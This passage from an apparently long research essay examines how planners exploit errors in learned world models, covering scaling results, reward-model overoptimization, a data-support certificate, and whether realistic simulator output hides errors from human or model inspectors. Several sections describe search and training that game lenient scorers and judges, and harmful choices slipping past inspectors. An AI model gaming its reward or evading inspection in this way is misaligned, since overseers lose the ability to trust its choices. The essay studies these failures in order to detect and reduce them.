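|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.36 | 1.6 | 1.72 | 0.2 |
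| 100 | 0.28 | 7.0 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | 11.0 | 0.56 | 7.0 |

With 100 candidates, the larger simulator is much better by both measures. But with 1,000 candidates, its choices have a value of only 0.56 and are as overrated as the smaller simulator's were with 100. The best number of candidates rises from about 16 to about 100, so cutting the glitch rate tenfold lets the planner consider only about six times as many candidates before results get worse.

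Ordinary random error is much easier to overcome by improving the simulator. If the candidates hardly differ in true value and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation *s*, the winner is overrated by about *sM*, where *M* is again the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers. With 16 candidates, *M* is 1.77. If a better simulator halves *s*, the winner is overrated by as much as before only when *M* reaches 3.53, which takes nearly 3,000 candidates. If the candidates' true values vary as much as the original errors did, reaching the same overrating as before takes about 50 million candidates.

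The benefit of a larger simulator therefore depends on which errors it removes.

### What more parameters and pretraining change

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simple animations of balls moving, colliding and falling. The models had 22 million to 310 million parameters, and the training sets had 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model received the first three frames and generated the rest. The researchers then compared the balls' velocities with the correct ones.

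For balls moving at constant speed, with speeds and sizes within the training range, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model trained on the least data to 0.012 for the largest model trained on the most. The measurement method alone accounts for 0.010. Outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range. More data and parameters didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. As the middle-sized model's training set grew a hundredfold, its error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

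The largest model would look almost perfect on familiar scenes. But a planner that searches widely also considers unfamiliar actions, whose outcomes may lie outside the range where scale helped. The errors there may also be systematic. Kang and colleagues found that the models tended to copy the closest training example. For example, after training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction for no physical reason.

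Results were more encouraging for new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, and ten of the 70 possible combinations never appeared in training. When the training set grew from 6 combinations to 60, the share of videos that people judged physically implausible fell from 67 to 10 percent. The number of training videos also grew tenfold, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from variety. Still, the result suggests that a simulator doesn't need an example of every situation if its training data include enough related ones.

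These models were tiny by current standards, and the experiment didn't test the effects of an agent's actions. *Principia* (2026) tests much larger video generators on physical laws, with a separate consistency score for each law. Going from 2 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the score of Nvidia's Cosmos-2.5 by 0.24 for friction and 0.13 for inertia, but lowered it by 0.09 for how objects bounce and 0.06 for momentum. Wan2.2 improved more when it went from 5 billion to 14 billion, including by 0.40 for friction and 0.32 for gravity, but its momentum score fell by 0.05. A larger version of either model could therefore help a robot predict how far a block will slide and still give it wrong predictions about a collision between two blocks.

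Better pretraining can help where a larger predictor doesn't. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, an 81-fold larger predictor didn't help the planner look further ahead, but the choice of pretrained image encoder mattered. One test compared an expert's actions with slightly altered copies. With the best of five encoders, 13 percent of the copies scored better than the original, and with the worst, 35 percent did. When the alternatives were random actions, the expert's actions scored best almost every time with all five encoders, so that test alone would have missed a difference that matters when a planner searches among similar actions.

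Even a large improvement in prediction may not lead to better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) gives figures for the case mentioned earlier, in which the least accurate of three simulators was the best for reaching distant goals. The simulators had one-step errors of 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, where 1 is the error from assuming that nothing moves. With the longer of two time limits, the planner reached 80, 14 and 26 percent of those goals, respectively. The paper limits this finding to one task, one planner and one class of model. The simulators also differed in their training, so the result is not direct evidence about the effect of size.

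### More action data or a better video generator?

*World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several video generators as simulators for the same planner. A vision-language model proposes plans, the simulator generates a video of each, and the vision-language model chooses among them. In the recognition task, the agent moves around a building to identify a partly hidden object. In the navigation task, it must find the place where a photograph was taken.

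They tested the generators as released, then trained them further on recordings of actions and the resulting views from buildings that weren't in the test. The table gives success rates in percent over 551 recognition episodes and 144 navigation episodes.

| Simulator | Parameters | Recognition, as released | Recognition, with action data | Navigation, as released | Navigation, with action data |
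|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.3 | – | 35.4 | – |
| SVD | 1.5B | 57.7 | 61.0 | 40.3 | 43.1 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 2B | 55.4 | 60.3 | 36.8 | 41.7 |
| LTX-Video | 2B | 56.1 | 57.5 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Wan2.2 | 5B | 55.4 | 56.3 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Wan2.1 | 14B | 58.3 | 62.6 | 38.2 | 45.1 |
| Wan2.2 | 14B in use at a time | 59.5 | 62.4 | 43.1 | 46.5 |

On recognition, SVD trained on action data did better than either 14B model as released. The larger Wan2.2 was pretrained on much more web video than Wan2.1, but the two performed almost equally well after training on action data. With Wan2.1, increasing the action data from 400 to 80,000 examples raised success from 60.3 to 63.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding action data is more effective than upgrading the video generator.

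That conclusion is too broad, because Runway Gen4, a proprietary generator, had the highest recognition rate, 64.8 percent, without this extra training. The further training also replaced written prompts with direct action inputs, and most of the trained models received a panorama instead of a single view, so some of the benefit came from those changes. When SVD was trained on action data but received only the front view, it scored 57.9 percent on recognition, almost the same as before training, and 38.2 percent on navigation, which was worse. Wan2.1 improved with the front view alone, to 62.3 percent on recognition and 48.6 percent on navigation, so its gain didn't depend on the panorama.

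The scorer mattered as much as the simulator's size. The navigation agent succeeded 47.9 percent of the time with SVD when a simple measure of image similarity replaced the vision-language model as the scorer. With the original scorer and Wan2.1, which is about nine times as large as SVD, the agent succeeded 45.1 percent of the time.

These results show how useful each simulator was, but not how much the planner exploited its errors, because they don't compare predicted scores with true values.

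### Learning from actions the expert didn't take

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) made that comparison with a small model of the block-pushing task PushT. One version learned only from 206 demonstrations. The other also learned from 6,013 branches, each created by restoring the simulated environment to a recorded moment, adding random noise to the next eight actions and recording what happened. The model's size, the number of training updates and the number of candidates were the same for both, so the comparison isolates the effect of the action data.

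The regret and overrating in the table come from a test in which both versions scored the same 256 candidates in each of 1,911 situations. Regret and overrating are in units of roughly one pixel. The last two rows give the largest share of the target that the block covered at any point in an episode.

| Measure | Demonstrations only | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, demonstrated actions | 0.011 | 0.012 |
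| Error in the block's predicted position, random actions (pixels) | 14.8 | 7.1 |
| Regret | 7.56 | 2.77 |
| Overrating of the chosen candidate | 5.93 | 2.27 |
| Target covered, with planning (%) | 43.8 | 78.4 |
| Target covered, same model without planning (%) | 72.1 | 71.4 |

The branches reduced both regret and overrating by more than 60 percent at equal search effort. This is the clearest evidence so far that one kind of scale can reduce exploitation. The two versions predicted demonstrated actions equally well, so a test on those actions would not have shown the improvement. Without the branches, planning was much worse than letting the model act directly.

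The planner still chose overrated plans. With the branches, its chosen plans had a predicted average progress of 10.9 pixels but an actual average of 1.2. When Pandya scored the same kind of learned proposals with exact predictions, the block covered 12.2 percentage points more of the target. With the learned simulator, the block covered no more of the target than it did with a simple imitation policy (78.3 percent). In a second test, where a robot opened a door, more varied data raised the planner's success rate from 78.6 to 88.2 percent, but imitation alone succeeded 98.6 percent of the time.

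Pandya kept the number of candidates at 256, so the experiment doesn't show whether the branches also postpone the point where more search does harm. Branches are hard to collect on physical robots and live websites, which researchers can't reset exactly. Researchers could collect them on self-hosted copies of websites, but a simulator trained on that data might still be wrong about pages missing from the copies.

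### Varying size and search together

Testing whether the turning point moves would require simulators of several sizes, trained on the same action data and searched with candidate counts ranging from one to several thousand. No published experiment appears to do this, though *World-In-World* comes closest. When the average number of predictions per episode rose from 3 to 11, recognition success rose from 53.4 to 61.0 percent with SVD and from 56.6 to 62.6 percent with the larger Wan2.1. Neither simulator showed a turning point, but 11 predictions are too few to reveal rare errors. If one prediction in a hundred were badly wrong, only about one episode in ten would contain such an error. The agent also used the generated views as evidence about the hidden object, so more predictions could raise recognition success without improving its choice of actions.

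Researchers have varied size and search together for scorers that rate text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the ratings of a 6-billion-parameter model as the true values. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers it would prefer, then used them to choose among up to 60,000 answers. The true value of the chosen answer followed the formula

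$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Here *R* is the improvement over a random answer, and *d* measures how strongly the choice favours high scores. The constant α measures how quickly search helps at first, and β measures how quickly that benefit fades. The true value peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls.

Larger scorers led to better answers overall, and α and β changed smoothly with size. A small change in β can move the peak a long way because *d* grows slowly with N. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented numbers), the peak is at about 1,400 candidates. If a larger scorer lowers β to 0.16, the peak moves to about 47,000. By comparison, a tenfold reduction in the error rate in the glitch example moved the peak only from 16 to 100.

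Scorers of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times gave no improvement, while four times as much new data helped substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that scorers with equal error on test data hold up equally well under search, whether they reach that error through more parameters or more data. That would make test error a better guide than the PushT results suggest, but the test pairs in that study came from the same source as the answers the scorers had to rank.

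Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much search a given amount of data can support. They treat the true values of different answers as independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the scorer learns from *D* comparisons, and a fraction *p* of all possible answers is relevant to a given question, no method can achieve an average gain over a random answer of more than

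$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pD)\}}$$

For best-of-N, *K* is the same quantity as *d*² above. *K* limits the gain when there are few candidates, and the data limit the gain when there are many. If an answer doesn't appear in any comparison, the data give no reason to expect it to be better than average, however highly the scorer rates it. Search can therefore find real improvements only among answers that appear in the comparisons, and *D* comparisons include at most 2*D* answers.

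Because *K* grows with the logarithm of N, ten times as much data supports roughly ten times as many candidates. But the maximum gain rises slowly. Increasing *pD* from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by 14 percent, from 3.90σ to 4.45σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter model's ratings as the true values. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding new questions, and compared up to 8,192 answers at a time. For all three sizes, the highest true value that search achieved grew roughly with the square root of ln *D*, as the theory predicts. For the smallest scorer, growth in proportion to ln *D* fitted the results almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

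These studies suggest that people building a planner should increase the action data along with the search, but applying the findings to simulators requires some caution. The theory assumes that knowing one answer's value doesn't help predict another's, whereas the result of pushing a cup four centimetres does help predict the result of pushing it five. A simulator might therefore learn more from each example. But its errors can build up over several predicted steps, which doesn't happen when a scorer evaluates a finished answer.

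### Fewer errors, harder search

If a share *p* of candidates triggers a glitch, the chance that a search of N candidates includes at least one is approximately

$$1 - e^{-pN}$$

The chance that a planner finds an error to exploit depends only on the product of the simulator's rate of such errors and the number of candidate plans compared. If the error rate halves each year while the number of candidates doubles, the chance stays the same.

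The strongest argument for larger simulators is that planners don't have to search harder. With perfect scores, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the expected true value of the best candidate only from 2.51 to 3.24. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* that planners can search much less than usual and remain competitive. The amount of search needed varied with the simulator and the task, so they test reduced amounts for each pair and keep one whose results stay within a set margin of the full search. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, 16 candidates were enough when a vision-language-action model proposed the actions. With 16 candidates and a glitch rate of 1 in 1,000, a planner would encounter a glitch in only 1.6 percent of its decisions.

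Using a more capable model to generate candidates may not increase exploitation either. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gap between predicted and true values hardly changed, and the true value peaked after almost the same amount of search.

The best argument for the opposite view is that some planners already search so widely that they can encounter even rare glitches. V-JEPA 2 made 8,000 predictions to choose one movement, and the large PushT search compared 9,000 action sequences. If 1 in 100,000 sequences has a glitch, a search of 9,000 has a 9 percent chance of including one, and ten such searches have a 59 percent chance. These figures assume independent candidates, so they may understate the risk for the cross-entropy method. Developers also have a good reason to search widely on tasks such as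 PushT, since the small search usually failed.

A larger simulator could therefore be safe enough for one agent but not for another. At a glitch rate of 1 in 1,000, a web agent that compares three links would encounter a glitch in 0.3 percent of its decisions, while a robot that compares 8,000 independent movements would almost always encounter one.

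## Can realistic output hide the errors that remain?

A simulator error does less harm if someone notices that the imagined outcome looks wrong. In *Video Language Planning*, blocks jumped into place, so a person watching the clip could have rejected the plan. A larger simulator might avoid such obvious flaws but still be wrong about which action works. People and automatic scorers would then lose a warning sign, while the planner would keep exploiting the simulator's errors.

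Whether realistic output hides the remaining errors depends on how fast each kind of error declines. In the invented figures below, an inspector sees only the predicted outcome of each chosen action.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Small simulator | Large simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful choices | 200 | 100 |
| Spotted by the inspector | 150 | 20 |
| Missed by the inspector | 50 | 80 |

The larger simulator halves the harm when there is no inspector, but raises the number of harmful actions from 50 to 80 when an inspector can stop the agent. If the inspector had spotted 60 of the larger simulator's 100 harmful choices, only 40 would have got through. The errors would still be harder to see, with the share missed rising from 25 to 40 percent, but they would do less damage than the smaller simulator's.

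Filtering can hide errors even if the simulator stays the same. When a planner discards every imagined outcome with a visible flaw, the overrated candidates that remain all look right, much like the unsafe choices by Khattar and colleagues' robot that were missed.

### A sharp video and the wrong action

In an example from *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, by Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, a simulated robot arm has to move its red tip to a target. A video model generates a clip of each candidate movement, and the planner measures how far from the target the tip ends up. One clip was sharp and showed the tip reaching the target, so the planner chose that movement, but the arm missed when it carried out the movement. With the paper's own method, CURE, the new clip showed a blurred arm with ghost images, but the planner chose the best movement available.

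To find out whether this was typical, they studied a simulated version of Language-Table, in which a robot pushes a block towards a target. They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random action averages 1. The table compares two ways of picking the 22 percent of decisions that seem most trustworthy. One uses a certificate the paper introduces, and the other uses PSNR, which measures how closely a generated clip matches a real one, pixel by pixel.

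| Basis for trust | Regret, trusted decisions | Regret, other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| PSNR | 0.49 | 0.26 |

Clips that matched reality more closely, as measured by PSNR, tended to accompany worse decisions. This is probably a result of pooling several models, because PSNR and regret were almost uncorrelated within any one model (about −0.03). PSNR is also an imperfect measure of what an inspector would notice. It requires a real clip for comparison, and a sharp clip that puts a small block in the wrong place can still match most of the pixels.

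The paper also compares whole models using Fréchet Video Distance, a measure of realism on which lower is better. The standard model scored 22 and CURE's scored 80, but the standard model's regret was 3.1 times as high. A model can therefore produce more realistic video and still lead to worse decisions. The test clips showed actions from the recorded data, so they favoured a model trained to fit the most common actions. The two models shared an architecture and differed in how Kim and colleagues trained them, so this comparison can't show whether realism and good decisions diverge as models grow.

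Zhang and colleagues likewise found in *World-In-World* that visual quality doesn't guarantee success at a task. Yuan and colleagues saw little or no gain from the selectors they tested on robots, which included measures of visual quality and physical consistency.

### A certificate based on error and support

Instead of judging a video by its appearance, the certificate asks whether the data justify the planner's choice. It compares the planner, π, with a simple rival that takes the same action *b* in every scene:

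$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\big] - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi \rVert$$

Here *x* is the scene, *û*(*x*, *b*) is the predicted score of action *b*, and *û*_π(*x*) is the average predicted score of the actions the planner takes. The first term is therefore the planner's predicted advantage over the rival, averaged over scenes.

The second term allows for how wrong that advantage could be. The simulator's error, ε̂, is estimated from recordings held back from training and excludes any error shared by all the actions in a scene. Each weight in α̂, which measures support, is the probability that a policy takes an action divided by the probability of that action in the training data. If the planner always takes an action that appears only 1 percent of the time in the data, the weight is 100. The double bars stand for the root mean square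 difference between the two sets of weights over the training data.

Suppose a robot can push a block left or right, the simulator's predicted score is 0.3 higher for left, and ε̂ is 0.05. The planner always pushes left, and the rival always pushes right. If the training data contain the two pushes equally often, the difference in weights is 2 in size, and the certificate is 0.3 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.2. If only one recorded push in a hundred went left, the size is about 10, and the certificate falls to about 0.3 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.2. The data therefore support the same predicted advantage in the first case but not in the second.

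Kim and colleagues certify a simulator if the result is above −τ for every action *b*, where τ is a small tolerance. This test is fairly weak because a robot can do better than one that always pushes left and still choose badly in many scenes. A stricter version applies the formula to one scene at a time. If the estimates are right, a decision that passes has regret of at most τ relative to the actions with enough support. The figures of 0.06 and 0.38 come from this stricter version.

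Those figures partly reflect how much data each simulator had. With low support, 0.5 percent of the training clips departed from a default action, compared with 5 percent for partial support and 25 percent for high support. The certificate passed 4, 25 and 37 percent of decisions at the three levels, so most of the decisions it passed came from settings where decisions tended to be better anyway. It still distinguished good decisions from bad ones within a single model, where its correlation with regret was −0.40.

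The theory assumes a fixed set of actions and a single action per clip. It also assumes that nothing outside the recorded scene influenced both the action and its result. For instance, if a robot's operators pushed hard only when a block felt heavy, the simulator could learn that hard pushes barely move blocks. A web agent that can type any text has no fixed set of actions, and developers can rarely count how often a particular click on a particular page appears in a language model's training data.

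### What to do when the certificate fails

CURE uses the certificate to choose among three remedies. The first, reweighting, gives rarely recorded actions more influence during training, and further training can then focus on the actions the planner tends to choose. The second, additional rollouts, averages an action's score over several generated clips. The third executes actions that the data rarely contain and adds the results to the training data. The table gives average regret over four test environments.

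| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More rollouts only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New data only, where needed | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

New data helped most when support was low. On Language-Table, adding 300 clips of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 more from the original source reduced it only to 0.38. Collecting clips where the simulator was most uncertain also reduced it to 0.38. The simulator's uncertainty was therefore a poor guide to what it hadn't learned, so it would also be a poor warning of errors when the output has no visible flaws.

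More search couldn't make up for missing data. Going from 16 candidates to 128 reduced the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30 with partial support, but regret stayed at about 0.75 with low support.

### Success that nobody has tested

If realistic predictions can be wrong, a success rate measured inside the simulator can be wrong too. *FLEX-WAM* (Khorrambakht, Amigo et al., 2026) describes a world action model that solves a puzzle in which a robot arm presses buttons on a four-by-four board. Pressing a button changes its light and its neighbours' lights, and each task takes four to seven presses. The model proposes movements and predicts their results, and a tree search explores the predictions until one shows the goal.

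The search succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts. Khorrambakht and colleagues state that they counted a plan as successful when its imagined final state reached the goal, and that they left execution to future work. Readers could easily mistake an 80 percent success rate on a named robotics benchmark for the share of puzzles that the robot solved.

The search also stops at the first imagined solution, even if that solution is false. The median search took 228 steps to reach the goal. If one step in a thousand produced a false solution, a search that long would have about a 20 percent chance of encountering one. In *Video Language Planning*, most videos of the line task appeared to succeed, but the robot rarely completed it. The puzzle runs in simulation software, so researchers could execute its plans without a physical robot.

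*FLEX-WAM* also identifies an error that is hard to see in any single video. A model trained to generate actions and predictions together can produce plausible futures that barely respond to the commanded action. Khorrambakht and colleagues tested for this by giving the model a stop command partway through a block-pushing task and measuring how far its images drifted from the last scene before the stop. In ordinary joint training, the model's response to actions improved at first and then declined. They corrected this by monitoring the response and, when it weakened, training the model more often as a pure simulator.

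If a simulator ignored its action inputs and showed the same successful push for every candidate action, each clip could still look perfect. An inspector would notice the problem only by comparing clips of different actions. Comparing a prediction with the real result can expose other errors. For example, a version of the model trained on two hours of recorded data predicted a box that wasn't there, and the camera image showed the mistake.

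### Fluent predictions of web pages

A language model used as a scorer may also miss an error in a prediction that reads well. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made two altered versions of pages from the simulated store WebShop, one missing the product the agent needed and the other missing only irrelevant products. GPT-4o rated the first version 0.82 as a prediction and the second 0.47, although only the first would make the agent choose the wrong action. Two measures of text similarity also scored the first version higher, because removing one product leaves most of the page unchanged.

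A product missing from the simulated page makes the agent underrate a good action. An invented product could make the agent overrate an action, and this error may be just as hard to catch because it also changes little of the page.

Huang and colleagues also found that a simulator can predict most pages exactly and still mislead an agent. Before further training, their simulator predicted 79 percent of WebShop pages exactly. They let an agent based on Qwen3-8B shop in the simulated store, then replayed its actions in WebShop itself. The replayed actions succeeded in only 34.5 percent of the tasks that the agent could solve in WebShop directly. They then trained the simulator further, rewarding it when a reference model gave the recorded next action the same probability on the predicted page as on the real one. The replay success rate rose to 48.3 percent, while the share of pages predicted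 exactly stayed at 79 percent. With GPT-5 as the agent, the replay success rate rose only from 73 to 74 percent.

A judge can overlook missing information even when it is given the correct answer. In an example from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), an agent in the household game ALFWorld goes to a countertop with apples, bread and knives on it. The prediction included none of these items, only that the next observation "will describe the contents of countertop 1" or mention anything special about it. The judge, Qwen3-235B, had the real observation but still gave the prediction full marks.

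Training can exploit that weakness. When the developers used the judge's graded scores as the reward for predictions, the agent's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 13.0 to 3.6 percent. The rate was 14.5 percent with pass-or-fail scores and 32.6 percent with a reward based on how close the predicted text was in meaning to the real text.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cite studies in which language models preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and were swayed by fake references and rich formatting. Those studies concern general text, and none of the experiments on simulated environments gave a planner's scorer both a fluent but false prediction of a page and a clumsy but true one. The experiments are good evidence that a scorer can miss small but decisive errors, but weaker evidence that it favours fluency itself.

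Format checks can miss these errors too. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to predict how software, games and other environments would respond to an action. The best, GPT-6 Astra, was right 49.6 percent of the time. Across all models, 53 percent of wrong answers contained a value that contradicted the real result, and such an answer can still be correctly formatted. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap for models of games that language models wrote as code. A mechanical check accepted 134 of 135, but only 28 matched the reference exactly.

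### When realism and accuracy improve together

Many visible flaws are also errors that planners exploit. Stopping blocks from teleporting makes a simulator look more realistic and removes a false route to the goal. Better predictions of physics should often have both effects, so a simulator that looks more realistic will often be more accurate.

Text simulators can also improve in both respects. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trained a simulator to write descriptions that let a judge distinguish the real result of an action from the result of a different action. The table shows how often the judge picked the right page. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The first and last simulators were trained on the same data.

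| Simulator | Correct page picked (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained to reproduce whole pages | 47.8 |
| WebWorld-8B, which predicts whole pages | 70.2 |
| WebDreamer's 7B simulator | 74.5 |
| Trained to distinguish results | 80.8 |

The more informative descriptions also helped an agent choose actions. On WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o completed 21.8 percent of tasks when it ranked five candidate actions directly, and 28.5 percent when it also received the predictions. But the first row shows that a simulator can learn to produce text formatted like a web page without indicating which action led to that page.

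Stronger models may be harder to mislead, or less likely to mislead a judge. In the experiments on judge-based rewards, Qwen3-8B lost almost no performance on customer-service tasks, whereas the weaker Qwen2.5-7B did much worse in ALFWorld with graded scores. The developers attribute this to the stronger starting model, although the tasks differed too. In *GlobeBench*, closed models were right more often than open-weight ones, and a smaller share of their wrong answers contained a false value (48 percent compared with 58). If errors became better hidden as models improved, we might expect that share to be larger for the closed models. But this is only weak evidence against the claim, because an answer with a false value can also have visible faults.

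In the Language-Table experiment, image quality wasn't a useful warning, because PSNR was unrelated to regret within each model. Making the images more realistic would therefore not hide a useful warning. The claim that realism hides errors applies better to flaws such as teleporting objects, from which an inspector can tell that the prediction is false.

Some decisive errors leave no visible sign, however good the simulator is. A bottle shown 10 centimetres from its real position can look natural, and so can a page with the wrong price. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) points out that a small error can change the choice when two candidates are nearly tied. More realistic output does not help an inspector find these errors, although a more accurate simulator should make fewer of them.

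### A test across simulator sizes

To test the claim, researchers could train simulators of several sizes on the same data and use them with the same scorer and sets of candidates. They would need an environment they can reset, such as a robot simulation or a self-hosted website, so that they could execute every candidate and measure its true value. For each size, they would count the decisions in which the planner chose an overrated candidate and lost more than a set amount of true value.

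Inspectors would then see the starting scene, the chosen action and its imagined outcome, but not the real result. They should include both people and language models. Real outcomes should be mixed in with the imagined ones, because otherwise an inspector who calls everything false would get a perfect score. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar measure, the Web Turing Score, in which a language model tries to tell real web environments from generated ones. Inspectors in this test would also need to judge how realistic an outcome looks separately from whether it is correct, as Saban and colleagues do by rating the realism of a response apart from its outcome.

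The main comparison would be the number of harmful choices that inspectors miss per 1,000 decisions, with the false-alarm rate held constant across simulator sizes. If that number stays level or rises as simulators grow, while the total number of harmful choices falls, realism is cancelling the safety benefit of better predictions. If the number missed falls but the share missed rises, the errors are harder to see but less harmful overall. If both the number and the share fall, larger simulators are reducing exploitation without hiding the remaining errors. Researchers should repeat the comparison with stronger inspectors, because one model may easily detect a flaw that another misses.

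The largest simulators would need the most decisions. If only 1 percent of a simulator's decisions were harmful, collecting 100 examples would take about 10,000 decisions. Kim and colleagues already have part of what such a test requires. They tried models with 7 million to 340 million parameters, and the 2-billion-parameter video generator CogVideoX-2B, in settings where they could measure regret. Showing inspectors the clips used to make those decisions would add the missing measurement, but the different architectures would have to be analysed separately.
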